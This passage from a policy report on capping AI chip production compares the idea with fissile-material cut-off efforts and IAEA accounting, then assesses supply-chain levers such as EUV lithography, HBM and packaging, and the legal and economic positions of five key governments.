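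Koopmanschap and Barten also leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, which they say could become obstacles before the technical limits do. These problems probably would come first in a fab. Under an agreement between the United States and China, Chinese inspectors might have to examine TSMC's production records and American inspectors might have to examine SMIC's, and each government would suspect the other's inspectors of spying.

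## Fissile material production bans as a model

The closest precedent for a cap on AI chips is the effort to stop countries making plutonium and highly enriched uranium for nuclear weapons. Governments have failed for more than 30 years to agree on a treaty banning this production, although most of the major nuclear powers stopped anyway. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has accounted for the same materials in civilian plants for decades.

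### Why the material limits the number of weapons

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Centrifuges spin uranium gas to raise that share, and most power reactors need 3.5% to 5%, according to World Nuclear News' *Urenco’s Capenhurst site produces LEU+ in first trial run*. Uranium at 20% or above counts as highly enriched (HEU), and weapons typically use about 90%. Plutonium forms inside reactors when the more common isotope, uranium-238, absorbs neutrons. A reprocessing plant then separates it chemically from the spent fuel.

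Every type of nuclear explosive needs fissile material, according to *Global stocks and production of fissile materials, 2024*, by Friess, Kütt and colleagues. Each weapon takes several kilograms, so the amount a country has produced sets an upper limit on its arsenal. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, uses production estimates to help work out how many warheads each country has.

A ban on production would stop that upper limit from rising but would not lower it. The International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), an independent group of experts, estimates that about 140 tonnes of plutonium were in weapons or available for them at the start of 2025. At 8 kg per weapon, the IAEA's working figure, that is enough for 17,500 weapons, compared with the roughly 12,000 that exist. There were also 1,100 tonnes of highly enriched uranium available, according to IPFM's *The 2025 update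 on fissile material stocks* (2026).

### The treaty effort

In December 1993 the UN General Assembly agreed by consensus to recommend a verifiable treaty banning the production of fissile material for weapons. The Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva, asked the Canadian ambassador Gerald Shannon to find terms for the talks. By March 1995 the delegations had agreed to form a committee but still disagreed about whether the treaty should cover existing stocks. Shannon's mandate let any delegation raise the question once talks began, according to NTI's *Proposed Fissile Material (Cut-off) Treaty (FMCT)*. This compromise got the mandate accepted but left the main dispute unresolved. The committee never started work, and a second one, appointed in 1998, lapsed a year later.

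The Conference works by consensus, and Pakistan has repeatedly withheld its agreement. It worries about India's larger stocks, and argued in 2013 that a ban on only new production would "lock in the advantage of those with the larger stockpiles". In 2025 Pakistan again called such a treaty a "non-starter", because it would leave "thousands of tons" in place. By IPFM's figures, the material available for weapons is closer to 1,240 tonnes, but the objection applies at either amount.

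Other countries share the concern. In November 2025 Cuba said it had abstained in a UN vote on a decision about the treaty because stocks would remain uncontrolled. Egypt voted in favour but insisted that the treaty must cover them, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). The General Assembly later adopted the decision by 166 votes to 2, with 9 abstentions (Reaching Critical Will, *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025*, 2025). Egypt said the decision only kept the treaty on the Assembly's agenda.

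There was no breakthrough in 2026 either. In May the five-yearly review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row, mainly because of disputes over Iran, according to the Arms Control Association's *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle*. In August Pakistan took over the presidency of the Conference on Disarmament. According to Associated Press of Pakistan's *International security environment deteriorated markedly* (2026), Pakistan's representative warned against blaming the deadlock on the Conference's procedures. The warning has some merit, since the same body negotiated the ban on chemical weapons. But the Conference works by consensus, which makes it easy for one dissatisfied country to block its work.

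### Stopping without a treaty

France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States each maintain a voluntary moratorium on producing fissile material for weapons. Experts believe that China has stopped too, but it refuses to commit itself, according to IPFM's *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (2026). China's last report on its civilian plutonium covered 2016, according to IPFM's *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026).

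| Country | Plutonium in or available for weapons, tonnes | Production for weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | about 88 | voluntary moratorium |
| United States | 38.4 | voluntary moratorium |
| France | about 6 | voluntary moratorium |
| United Kingdom | 3.2 | voluntary moratorium |
| China | about 3 | probably stopped, no commitment |
| India | under 1 | makes plutonium |
| Pakistan | under 1 | makes plutonium and HEU |
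| Israel | under 1 | probably makes plutonium |
| North Korea | under 1 | able to make both |

*Stocks at the start of 2025, as estimated by IPFM.*

The countries that promised to stop producing fissile material for weapons already had as much as they thought they needed, so they gave up little. The countries with the smallest stocks are the ones still producing it. AI companies and their governments are closer to the second group, because they all want more chips than they have. The moratoria are therefore weak evidence that governments would accept a chip cap now. They suggest that agreement would be easier once the leading countries felt they had enough computing power, but a cap would achieve much less by then.

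The moratoria also allow production for other military uses. In June 2026 the British government asked Urenco, a uranium enrichment company with British, Dutch and German owners, to help it restart production of uranium for submarine reactors. Those reactors use weapons-grade fuel, so Britain would have to show that none of it went into warheads. The United States will face the same problem if it resumes production for its navy, as it plans to.

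Urenco's founding treaty of 1970 forbids the joint company from making weapons-grade uranium for weapons. It does not forbid making submarine fuel or stop Britain from building a separate military plant with the same centrifuges. IPFM thinks the partner countries could block the supply of centrifuges only by voting against it inside the company that makes them, and the Dutch government has already signalled its approval. A chip agreement that banned production only for a stated purpose, such as training large models, would have a similar gap.

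### How the IAEA accounts for material

The IAEA checks civilian nuclear material in countries that have promised not to build weapons. Plant operators divide their sites into material balance areas, where they measure whatever enters, leaves or remains. At the end of each period, operators take a physical inventory and inspectors verify it. They then calculate:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

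The answer is rarely zero even when nobody has stolen anything, because every term contains measurement error and some material sticks to pipes and equipment. Inspectors must judge whether the discrepancy is too large to be an error.

The IAEA judges how much loss matters by a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone might make a first bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or HEU containing 25 kg of uranium-235. The agency's timeliness goals reflect how quickly a country could turn the material into a weapon. Inspectors aim to detect a missing significant quantity within one month for separated plutonium or HEU, three months for plutonium still in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium.

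Large plants make these goals hard to meet. Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant was designed to separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. The IAEA's planning figure for the standard error of a yearly balance at such plants is 1% of throughput, which would be 80 kg at Rokkasho. For inspectors to have a 95% chance of detecting a loss, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the loss must be about 3.3 times the standard error, or 264 kg. This is 33 significant quantities. Monthly balances would help, but even if the error fell in proportion, the detectable loss would be 22 kg, nearly three significant quantities, and a thief could lower the chance of detection by taking less each month.

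Japan disclosed such a discrepancy in 2003. Its older Tokai plant could not account for 206 kg of plutonium, about 3% of what it had separated since 1977. Recalculation later reduced the gap to 59 kg, and nobody found evidence of theft. Because accounting alone cannot settle such cases, the IAEA also uses cameras, seals and checks on plant design.

Chip inspectors would have a similar problem with yield, but only until the factory tests its wafers and inspectors can number each working die. Numbered dies could still go missing, but measurement error could not hide the loss. The IAEA already counts sealed fuel assemblies in this way, and they are much easier to account for than plutonium in solution.

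### Producers, detection and dual use

Al Ramiah and colleagues cite the NPT and the IAEA as evidence that governments can control a dangerous technology through its physical inputs. Mauricio Baker was more guarded in his study of nuclear verification. He thought states could reduce the foreseeable problems of verifying AI agreements to a level already managed in nuclear arms control, but only after substantial preparation.

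AI chips have fewer producers than fissile material, so governments would have fewer places to control. Each nuclear-armed state built or acquired its own plants for making weapons material, so no single supplier could stop them all. Nearly every advanced AI chip depends on TSMC and a few other companies.

Detection is also probably easier for chips, because a secret factory for advanced chips would be much harder to build and supply than a secret centrifuge plant. A small centrifuge plant can fit in an ordinary industrial building, and North Korea kept one secret until it showed American visitors around in 2010. Satellite images can reveal larger plants, and Zhang (2026) used them to follow a Chinese enrichment plant at Emeishan from the start of construction in late 2024 to its apparent completion in April 2026. But the images cannot show how far the plant will enrich uranium, and they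 can leave doubt about whether a known facility is running. China's two new breeder reactors at Xiapu, for example, share one outlet for cooling water, so its temperature doesn't reveal which of them is operating. Inspectors would have similar trouble telling from outside what a chip factory was making.

Dual use is a more serious problem for chips than for fissile material. According to Anadolu's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, former IAEA head Mohamed ElBaradei called the right to civilian nuclear technology the "Achilles' heel" of the non-proliferation system, because the technical step from civilian enrichment to weapons material is fairly small. But an inspector with a sample can tell reactor fuel enriched to 5% from weapons material enriched to 90%, while an H100 that runs a chatbot is physically identical to one that trains a forbidden model. A ban on AI chips would therefore prevent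 permitted uses as well, whereas a ban on weapons-grade uranium can do little harm to civilian life.

Ownership also makes the politics different. Governments own almost all the material in weapons programmes and can decide to stop producing it, whereas companies own most AI chips and expect to profit from them. A government would therefore have to impose a cap on businesses that could lobby against it or sue. However, companies keep sales records and publish accounts, which military programmes do not.

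### Existing stocks and obsolescence

Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, and uranium-235 lasts far longer. Old stocks therefore stay useful until someone destroys them, and efforts to do that have stalled. The United States cancelled its plutonium disposal programme in May 2025, and Russia formally left the two countries' disposal agreement that October. The United States is now negotiating with five companies that might use nearly 20 tonnes of plutonium as reactor fuel or for research. France intends to put plutonium and uranium from warheads it retired in the 1990s into new ones as necessary.

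Chips lose their value much sooner than fissile material does. If chips last five years on average, a complete halt in production would shrink the stock by about two-thirds in five years, while a halt in plutonium production would leave the plutonium stock practically unchanged. This is the biggest advantage of a chip limit over a fissile material ban, and it weakens Pakistan's objection, because a country's early lead in chips would gradually disappear.

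How fast an existing lead shrank would depend on who received the new chips. If two countries got equal shares of new production, the gap between them would shrink by about a fifth each year. If shares followed past purchases, the leader would stay ahead permanently. Epoch AI attributed only about 5% of the world's chips to China, so a quota based on past purchases would probably be as unacceptable to Beijing as a ban on only future fissile material production is to Islamabad. Postponing the question, as Shannon did, could stall a chip agreement at the same point.

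MIRI's draft goes further than a production cut-off by also putting existing chips under inspection. Inspections would reassure a country with fewer chips that others were not using theirs for forbidden training, but they would not give that country an equal share of the chips.

### Defining a harmful amount

The analogy is weakest when a regulator needs to say how many chips are dangerous. Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis of the think tank Chatham House rejected the nuclear comparison in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023), partly because the evidence for an existential threat from AI is much less settled than the evidence about nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues support strict controls but concede that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous abilities. They chose 10^24 FLOP as a cautious limit, and training DeepSeek-R1, a model released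 in January 2025, had already taken about four times that.

Even if everyone accepted the limit, it would not translate into a fixed number of chips, because a small group of them can reach it by running for longer. A chip inspectorate would therefore have to choose both a number of chips to detect and a deadline for finding them. To stop a hidden group of 100 H100s from reaching the limit, for example, it would have to find them within about four months.

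Experts have disputed the nuclear figures too. In 1995 Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued that the IAEA's figure for plutonium was about eight times too high, because a skilled designer needs far less. But physics sets a fixed minimum for a bomb, while better algorithms keep reducing the hardware needed for AI. If the requirement fell threefold a year, a result that takes 1,000 H100s today would take 37 in three years.

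Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel could regularly lower the legal computing threshold, using broad tests of ability to see when developers achieve the same performance with less computation. But the panel would learn of each improvement only after someone had made it. Inspectors would also have to find ever smaller groups of chips, including groups that were too small to matter when their owners bought them.

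## Lithography machines, servicing, memory and packaging as leverage

Advanced chip factories depend on a few suppliers, many of them abroad. If a factory exceeded its allowance, or its government left the agreement, other countries could withhold machines, spare parts, memory or chemicals. Some of these steps would cut AI chip output within a few months and affect few other products. Others would take years, or would disrupt the production of phones and cars before that of AI chips.

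### New lithography machines

ASML, the only maker of EUV machines, sold 44 in 2024 and 48 in 2025, according to its *Financial performance*. Four of the 48 were High-NA machines, a newer type that prints finer lines. In its second-quarter results, ASML (2026) said it could make about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026, planned to increase that capacity by 30% for 2027 and was considering another 30% for 2028. That would mean roughly 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026), and ASML expects demand to exceed that. Ten High-NA machines were running at four customers by September, according to TrendForce's *ASML Advances High-NA EUV Toward HVM as 10 Systems Reportedly Go Live* (2026).

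ASML doesn't appear to publish a count of working EUV machines by country. Its country figures cover all its equipment, including older DUV machines.

| Destination | Share of ASML's equipment, 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 22% | 32% |
| South Korea | 25% | 31% |
| China | 33% | 23% |
| United States | 12% | 13% |

The 2025 figures come from Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects USD71 billion in revenue by 2030*. Shares vary a lot by quarter, and South Korea received 45% of the machines in the first quarter of 2026, according to Overclock3D's *ASML targets 25%+ increase in EUV machine shipments* (2026). China's share should include no EUV machines, because ASML says it has never shipped one there (Shah, Dey and Peverieri, *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*). Most EUV machines are therefore in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States.

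ASML sold about 300 EUV machines from 2018 through 2025. Another 65 in 2026 would bring the total to about 365, and production at the planned capacity would bring it to about 560 by the end of 2028. If ASML stopped deliveries at the start of 2027, chipmakers would have about 35% fewer machines at the end of 2028 than they now expect. If it kept making 65 a year instead of expanding, they would have about 12% fewer. The loss of capacity would be somewhat larger than these percentages because newer machines are faster.

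Refusing new orders for EUV machines would have little effect on AI chip output for about two years. A machine arrives more than a year after the customer orders it, according to TNW's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*. The chipmaker then has to install and adjust it, and making the first accelerators with it takes about another half-year. Holding back machines that were ready to ship might affect output after about one year.

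A ban on new machines would also have to cover upgrades. ASML's newest standard model prints 220 wafers an hour, 37% more than its predecessor, according to ASML's *Strategic report*. In 2025 the company also upgraded machines already in customers' factories to the same speed.

Even then, AI chip production might be the last to fall, since AI companies can outbid makers of phones and other devices for the remaining capacity. Withholding machines limits how far the whole industry can grow, but governments would still need factory licences to limit AI chips in particular.

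### Keeping installed machines running

Withholding service would take effect faster than withholding new machines. Inside an EUV machine, a laser hits droplets of molten tin and turns them into a plasma that gives off EUV light. Tin gradually dirties the mirror that collects the light, so engineers have to clean or replace it. The German company TRUMPF, which makes the laser, says the laser is available more than 99% of the time, but the company relies on a service network and a steady supply of spare parts to fix breakdowns.

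ASML employs around 10,000 customer support staff and fulfils more than 99% of requests for parts within 24 hours, according to ASML's *Customer support*. It keeps spare parts near its customers' machines. Its software uses measurements of finished patterns to correct the machines' settings. ASML and the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron also station full-time staff at chip factories to calibrate machines and replace parts, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. ASML earned €8.2 billion from service and upgrades in 2025, a quarter of its revenue.

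There is no good public estimate of how fast EUV machines would fail without this support. The nearest is from unnamed experts cited by ChinaTalk, who think the advanced DUV lithography, etching and deposition machines in Chinese factories would stop working within a year if allied companies withdrew. EUV machines might fail sooner, because they are more complex and depend on parts that few companies can make.

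Suppose a tenth of the remaining machines failed each month. About 53% would still work after six months and 28% after a year. AI chip output could fall more slowly, because a factory that used half its capacity for AI chips could maintain their output for about six months by cutting production of other chips. Finished wafers waiting for packaging would add a few more months of supply.

ChinaTalk gives several reasons to doubt the one-year estimate. Most field engineers at Chinese factories are locals, who would probably stay and work for the factories directly. RSLaser, a Beijing company, might supply replacement lasers for DUV machines, and unauthorised vendors already sell copied parts. ASML also trains its customers' engineers to maintain its machines, so a company like TSMC would start with considerable expertise. But skilled engineers can't do much without parts, and copies of EUV parts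 would be much harder to find.

Export controls provide some evidence that losing some service providers doesn't necessarily stop a factory. American toolmakers such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are barred from servicing China's advanced factories, but ASML and Tokyo Electron still service them, and the factories still make advanced chips. A cut-off by all the major suppliers would be much harder to withstand, and one may be coming. The U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) would press allied governments to require licences for servicing certain Chinese factories, and normally to refuse them. The bill had not become law by 22 July 2026, according to TrendForce's *USMCA Enters Annual Review* (2026).

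A service cut-off would also be hard to reverse. ChinaTalk expects that tools that fail without service will never return to use, though this may be too pessimistic if the original engineers later return with new parts. Withholding service could still permanently damage production of all kinds of advanced chips, so it would work better as a threat against a government leaving the agreement than as a routine penalty for a company slightly over its limit.

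### Claims about remote disabling

ASML can reportedly shut down its EUV machines remotely. Bloomberg reported in May 2024, citing anonymous sources, that ASML had reassured Dutch officials about this ability when they discussed a possible Chinese invasion of Taiwan (Taipei Times, 2024). ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment.

It is unclear how ASML would disable its machines remotely. TNW (2024) reported that ASML could do so through software updates the machines need during maintenance, and guessed that the software contains a kill switch. If the method depends on updates, a factory could try to refuse them and keep running for as long as the old software worked. Remote disabling would then have little advantage over withdrawing service except speed.

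The claim that the kill switches exist rests on anonymous sources, and nobody has publicly tested it. PauseAI treats it as fact and concludes that "in some important ways, the Pause button is already built", which is too strong. Even a working switch would be a poor way to enforce a production cap, because disabling a machine would stop it from printing phone processors as well as AI chips. Governments shouldn't rely on the switches when they design an agreement.

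### High-bandwidth memory

Withholding HBM would affect AI chips much more directly, because AI accelerators use almost all of it. According to Epoch AI, packaging companies need the memory at least eight weeks before a finished chip ships. If SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron stopped supplying it, chips that already contained memory would continue to reach customers for about two months. These would total about 6 million H100-equivalents at the production rate of the third quarter of 2026. Output would then fall as companies used up their stocks.

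Those stocks could be substantial. Nvidia and AMD hold components for future products, and Epoch AI assumes that most of their AI-related raw materials are HBM. Neither company publishes how much HBM it holds, so inspectors would have to count it before anyone could predict how long a cut-off would take to work.

SK Hynix has the most power of the three companies. TrendForce projections cited by TechSoda put its share of HBM, measured in bits, at about 50% in 2026, down from 59%, and Samsung's at 28%, up from 20%. Together, the two South Korean companies would supply nearly four-fifths of the world's HBM. Early supply-chain estimates give SK Hynix 60–70% of the HBM orders for Nvidia's Rubin chips. If SK Hynix alone stopped deliveries, Rubin production could at first fall by about that much.

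Samsung and Micron would struggle to fill the gap quickly, because they have little capacity to spare. TechSoda notes that a supplier whose memory misses Nvidia's certification for one generation of chips usually has to wait for the next. A new manufacturer would also have to learn to stack memory dies at a good yield, probably over several years.

Governments could reduce HBM supply gradually instead of stopping it. A 20% cut would mean roughly 20% fewer accelerators if each chip kept the same amount of memory. Designers could partly offset the cut by using less HBM in each chip, but those chips would be less useful for running large models. A moderate cut would therefore still slow the growth of AI computing.

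Normal supply could resume quickly if the memory makers kept their HBM lines ready, but more slowly if they had to switch those lines back from ordinary memory.

### Advanced packaging

Packaging has similar advantages, and governments would need only one company, TSMC, to cooperate. If TSMC refused to package new AI chips, deliveries would fall about two months later, with little effect on its other customers. TSMC could restart the lines within weeks if it kept the staff and machines ready.

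Withholding TSMC's packaging would work against a designer such as Nvidia, or against another factory that sends its dies to TSMC. It can't restrain TSMC itself if TSMC or its government is breaking the agreement. In that case, other countries could withhold memory, which mostly comes from South Korea, or parts for TSMC's lithography machines.

Customers could also look for another packaging company. Koopmanschap and Barten find no alternative to CoWoS at a comparable scale or yield. PauseAI names ASE, another Taiwanese company, as probably the largest packager of AI chips. That looks wrong for the most advanced accelerators, though ASE could become a substitute.

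TSMC raised its CoWoS capacity nearly fivefold in the two years to the end of 2025, which suggests how soon competitors might offer an alternative. A competitor would start with less experience, but one that already does advanced packaging could probably supply a useful amount in one to three years. It could also buy equipment more easily than a new logic factory, which needs EUV machines from ASML. Packaging is therefore an excellent lever against a sudden violation, but it would weaken in a long dispute unless the agreement also covered the competitors.

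### Japanese photoresist and mask tools

Photoresist is the light-sensitive coating that chipmakers put on a wafer before printing a pattern. PauseAI names JSR, Shin-Etsu and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo of Japan and DuPont of the United States as the most important suppliers. A factory would have to stop when its photoresist ran out, and it can't store years' worth because the chemical deteriorates. But nearly every kind of chip needs photoresist, so a general cut-off would also halt production of chips for cars, phones and medical equipment. Suppliers could withhold only the EUV types, which would spare older factories but still affect phone processors and memory.

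Japan has already used this leverage once, though not to control AI. In July 2019 it tightened export rules on EUV photoresist and two other chipmaking materials bound for South Korea. Samsung and SK Hynix kept their factories running, the South Korean government supported domestic suppliers, and within months DuPont announced plans to make EUV photoresist in South Korea. The episode shows how quickly customers look for alternatives once they consider a supplier unreliable, but not what a real shortage would do, because Japan had not imposed a complete ban.

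Withholding new mask tools would take effect more slowly. Japanese companies make much of the equipment for producing and checking masks, and Lasertec is the main supplier of machines that inspect EUV masks with EUV light. Factories can keep using the masks they have, so this would mainly delay new chip designs, for phone processors as well as AI chips. Existing mask tools also need servicing, but how quickly they would fail without it is as uncertain as it is for lithography machines.

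### Comparing the levers

The times below are rough judgments based on production times and the suppliers' positions. They assume that all suppliers of the item cooperate.

| Supply withheld | Time before AI chip output falls | Effect on other chips | Ease of reversal | Time before a substitute appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New EUV machines | 1–2 years | large | sales can resume, but lost capacity takes years to build | probably a decade or more |
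| EUV servicing | months, but never measured | large | difficult after machines fail | some repairs at once, key parts much later |
| HBM | about 2 months, plus stocks | small | weeks or months | several years for a new maker |
| CoWoS packaging | about 2 months | small | weeks | 1–3 years |
| Photoresist | a few months, plus stocks | very large | quick | 1–2 years from existing rivals |
| Mask tools | probably a year or more | large, mainly new designs | quick | several years |

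HBM and packaging are the best levers for enforcing a yearly cap because restricting them takes effect within the same year, affects mainly AI chips and can be partial. HBM also has the advantage that most of its makers are in a different country from TSMC. Restricting EUV machines is better suited to controlling chipmaking capacity five or ten years from now.

MIRI's treaty similarly restricts equipment more tightly than chips, because equipment can keep producing chips long after its buyer leaves the treaty. Countries outside the treaty could buy neither, which the notes on *If Anyone Builds It* present as an incentive to join.

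About 95% of the lithography systems ASML has sold in the last 30 years are still in use, including nearly all of a model introduced in the early 1990s. EUV machines are too new for anyone to know whether they will last as long. They also need ASML's support, so a country that left the treaty might lose the use of its machines much sooner. But suppliers would have to withhold parts and service for years, and the country could stockpile parts before leaving, so MIRI is right to propose restricting the machines before they are sold.

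### Whether pressure breeds substitutes

Each time governments use a chokepoint, they give its targets a reason to replace it. American export controls since October 2022 are the best available test of this objection, and the results are mixed.

Chinese factories kept buying a lot of foreign equipment after the controls began. They spent $38 billion on imported tools in 2024, or 39% of the main suppliers' revenue, according to a US House committee report cited in NTD's *Bipartisan Bill Seeks Tougher Curbs on Chinese Chipmaking Tools*. Applied Materials, Lam and KLA still earned $19 billion in China in 2025, although direct shipments from the United States fell by 34%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*. If Chinese tools had become adequate substitutes in every category, these sales should have fallen much more. However, some of the purchases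 were probably stockpiling, which also weakens later controls.

China's falling share of ASML's sales is weaker evidence of substitution than it seems, because most of the drop comes from higher sales elsewhere. ASML expects the share to fall from about 30% of total revenue in 2025 to about 20% in 2026. But its total revenue is growing quickly, so its sales to China would fall only from about €9.8 billion to €9 billion.

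China has gone furthest in replacing foreign chipmaking tools where its own companies were already close to their foreign rivals. ChinaTalk judges China's etching and deposition tools to be at or near the level needed for advanced chips, though the machines may be slower and their makers couldn't replace all the foreign ones quickly. It considers lithography a much greater weakness. China had subsidised its toolmakers before 2022, so export controls can't account for all their progress, and no study cleanly separates the effects of the controls from those of the subsidies.

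ASML's experience suggests that replacing its EUV machines would take a long time. The company introduced its standard EUV platform in 2013 and shipped the first machine for high-volume production in 2018. High-NA machines took almost ten years of work, even though ASML already had EUV technology, suppliers and customers. A new competitor could learn from existing machines and might have more government support, but it would have to develop mirrors, light sources and software that work together.

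The objection therefore matters most for long agreements and for technologies that are easier to develop. If a cap lasts five years, an EUV substitute that takes ten years to develop won't undermine it, but a new packaging company could. Unlike export controls aimed at China, a worldwide cap would also give Nvidia, Google and other rich customers a reason to finance substitutes. Governments could counter this by requiring every new packaging or HBM producer in a member country to get a licence before starting production, but they couldn't impose this on factories outside the agreement.

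## Consent of Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Japan and the United States

The United States, Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan regulate the companies that could enforce a production cap. All five have laws for restricting exports of chips or chipmaking technology, but none has a law written to limit how many AI chips its factories make.

### What each government could order

| State | What it would have to do | Main legal power today |
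|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | limit TSMC's AI chip and packaging output, admit inspectors | Foreign Trade Act, National Security Act |
| South Korea | limit high-bandwidth memory (HBM), withhold it from violators | Foreign Trade Act, industrial technology law |
| Netherlands | restrict EUV machines, parts and servicing | 2023 rule on chipmaking equipment, under EU law |
| Japan | restrict photoresist, mask tools and other equipment | Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act |
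| United States | limit its chip designers, Micron and factories on its soil | Export Control Reform Act |

The Dutch government can refuse a licence to export a listed machine or related software and technology. EU law lets a member state add items to the list on grounds of public security. Those grounds would justify withholding parts from a country that quit the agreement and started a forbidden project. The government would find it harder to argue that one more EUV machine for Taiwan or South Korea endangers Dutch security, and ASML could challenge a refusal in court.

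Taiwan requires licences for exports of "strategic high-tech commodities", and in 2025 it added Huawei and SMIC to the list of companies that exporters need a licence to supply. Its National Security Act makes it a crime to pass trade secrets in core technologies, such as advanced chipmaking, to foreign powers. The licences would be more useful for a cap, because most AI chips made in Taiwan are eventually exported and officials could approve a fixed quantity each year. An export quota would not cover chips that stayed in Taiwan, so a limit on production would need a new law.

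South Korea's industrial technology law protects "national core technologies", including advanced memory processes. A company that developed one with state money needs approval to transfer it abroad, and other companies have to notify the government. The law covers know-how but not shipments of memory, which the trade minister can restrict under the Foreign Trade Act to fulfil treaty duties on peace and security. Seoul would therefore have a stronger legal basis for restricting shipments if the cap were part of a treaty. Japan's law allows export licensing for security reasons, but Tokyo has a simplified procedure for exporting much of its chipmaking equipment to 42 friendly destinations, including Taiwan and South Korea.

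The United States has by far the longest legal reach. Its foreign direct product rule extends American export controls to goods that companies make abroad with American technology or equipment. In December 2024 Washington used this rule to require licences for HBM going to China, including HBM made in South Korea. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American tools, so Washington could restrict much of the world's trade in AI chips without other governments' consent. But it could not use the rule to put inspectors inside TSMC or SK Hynix, or to limit chips made and used in the United States. A lasting domestic cap would probably need an act of Congress.

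Taiwan's diplomatic status is another problem, because most countries don't recognise it as a state and China would object to its signing a treaty as one. A chip inspectorate could get round this by copying the arrangement for nuclear inspections. Taiwan has not belonged to the IAEA since the early 1970s, but the agency inspects its reactors under an agreement that also involves the United States.

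### What each economy would lose

Taiwan has the most at stake relative to its size. Its government expects the economy to grow by 13.28% in 2026, after 8.94% in 2025, and to pass $1 trillion, according to Veja's *Como a inteligência artificial fez a economia de Taiwan disparar 13%* (2026). The head of the island's chip industry association expects the industry's revenue to rise by more than 40% in 2026, to close to $300 billion, according to AFP's *Taiwan chip industry sees revenue soaring 40% in 2026 despite headwinds* (2026). That equals nearly 30% of the economy, but revenue overstates the industry's contribution because it includes imported materials and counts some chips twice as they pass between companies.

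TSMC had revenue of $122.4 billion and a net profit of $55.2 billion in 2025, according to Veja. If it paid about 16% of its pre-tax profit in tax, as in recent years, it paid around $10 billion, most of it in Taiwan. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the four largest AI chip designers spent about $15 billion on TSMC's logic dies and packaging that year, an eighth of its revenue. A cap at the current level would therefore reduce TSMC's existing earnings only a little, but it would prevent much of the growth TSMC is building factories for. Taiwan would also lose sales of AI servers, a market in which Foxconn alone claims a worldwide share of over 40%.

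Chips made up about $173 billion of South Korea's $710 billion in exports in 2025. If Samsung and SK Hynix had 79% of a $35 billion HBM market, they sold about $28 billion of it, equal to only 4% of all Korean exports. The two companies could also switch some HBM capacity to ordinary memory, which phone and computer makers are short of. But HBM is unusually profitable. SK Hynix made an operating profit of about 47 trillion won in 2025, and each trillion won of lost profit would cost the government up to about 250 billion won in national corporate tax.

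ASML's sales of €32.7 billion in 2025 equalled almost 3% of Dutch GDP. A cap on AI chips would not have to restrict sales of its machines, but governments that wanted to control capacity for the long term might hold EUV sales at 65 machines a year instead of the planned 85 in 2027 and 110 in 2028. ASML would then forgo up to €5 billion in sales in 2027 and €11 billion in 2028, at the 2025 average price of roughly €240 million per machine. Part of that loss would fall on foreign suppliers such as Zeiss and TRUMPF. The Dutch government would lose much less in tax revenue, since ASML's total tax bill is around €2 billion a year.

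Japan would lose the least. Tokyo Electron, its largest maker of chipmaking equipment, has yearly sales of about ¥2.4 trillion, less than half a percent of Japan's GDP. Most of the machines it sells make chips that a cap would not cover.

American companies have the most money to lose. Nvidia's chips sell for several times what they cost to make, so most of the price goes to the American designer rather than the factories in Asia. President Donald Trump said in November 2026 that he was open to "reasonable" AI regulation but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). A strict cap would probably put at least some of that value at risk, because investors have priced AI companies expecting computing power to keep growing.

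### Whether the chip industry protects Taiwan

Many Taiwanese call their chip industry a "silicon shield". They think China would hesitate to attack because a war could destroy factories that its economy needs, and that the United States would help defend factories it cannot replace. Nobody can measure how much protection this gives. China's claim to Taiwan is much older than TSMC, and American export controls already deny China the most advanced chips, so it has less to lose if the factories are destroyed. Even so, the belief affects what Taiwan's government would agree to.

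Washington treats the same concentration as a danger. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, told a Taipei trade show in September 2026 that "concentration without resilience is a vulnerability", according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s chip prowess is built on democracy and rule of law* (2026). The United States has been pressing Taiwan to move production. TSMC is investing $265 billion in Arizona, and Taiwan agreed earlier in 2026 to invest more in the United States in return for lower tariffs. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick still said in September that chip companies that don't manufacture in America would face tariffs, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan flexes chip diplomacy muscles* (2026).

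A cap could protect Taiwan's position by stopping other countries from building AI chip factories. Even a severe cap would leave the world dependent on TSMC for phone and computer processors, since most of the advanced logic dies made in 2025 went into products other than AI accelerators.

The danger to Taiwan depends on how governments divide a fixed total. TSMC can now expand in Arizona and at home at the same time, but under a cap, every AI chip whose production Washington moved to Arizona would be one fewer made in Taiwan. A government that had decided the world needed fewer AI chips might also be less willing to fight for the factories that make them. And an agreement between Washington and Beijing might let Chinese inspectors closely examine TSMC, the company Taiwan most wants to protect. A cap that guaranteed Taiwan's share of production would probably preserve most of the protection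 Taiwan gets from its chip industry, but a cap without that guarantee would probably weaken it.

### How the Netherlands and Japan came to agree in 2023

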